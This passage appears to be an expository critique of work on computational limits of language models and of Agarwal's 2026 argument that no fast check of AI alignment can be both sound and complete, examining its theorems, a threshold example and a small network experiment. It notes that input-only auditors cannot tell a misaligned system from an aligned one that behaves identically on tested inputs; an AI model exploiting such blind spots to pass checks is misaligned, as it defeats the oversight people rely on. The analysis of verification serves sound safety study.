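A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so it can't carry out a long check if it must answer yes or no at once. But it can write intermediate steps first. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps enough, because each step has the same limit and the token budget is too small for many tasks. However, token budgets have become large. Claude used 14 million tokens to find the core of its algorithm for 3-SAT. Sikka and Sikka also accept that several models working together can do more. The appropriate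 measure is the total work done by the system, including any programs it runs.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) claims more broadly that no polynomial-time check for whether an AI system is aligned can be both sound (it never approves a misaligned system) and complete (it approves every aligned one). Aligned here means that the system meets some formal standard of good behaviour on every possible input.

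One of Agarwal's two main theorems relies on the fact that verifying neural networks is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, then for many properties no perfect check is fast on every network, but one could still be fast when some parameter is small. For models that can carry out any computation, Agarwal uses the stronger result that verification is undecidable, but concedes that this result doesn't apply to deployed models with a fixed context length and limited numerical precision.

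Agarwal's other theorem relies on the fact that a fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs. An aligned system and a misaligned one might behave identically on all of them, in which case the verifier can't tell them apart. Agarwal's example is a system that outputs 1 whenever its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on can't distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and a verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. The proof therefore applies only to verifiers that can only test inputs, such as outside auditors without access to a model's weights.

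The paper's experiment has a similar weakness. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to give an output of at least 0.5 throughout a square. A fast interval-based method certified a region covering 49% of the square, but failed at 64% and above because its bounds were loose. Agarwal takes this failure as confirmation that a check can't be sound, complete and fast at once. But an exact check is easy here because the network has only two inputs. The hidden neurons correspond to 32 lines, which divide the plane into at most 529 cells, so a computer can settle the question by solving at most 529 small linear programs.

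Agarwal accepts that a check can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed, and for oversight, completeness is usually the one to give up. A checker can refuse to approve any system whose parameter exceeds a limit or whose check doesn't finish in time. For systems within the limit, an FPT algorithm can still be sound, complete and fast. How much is lost depends on how many good systems the limit excludes, and developers can reduce that number by designing systems to be easy to check.
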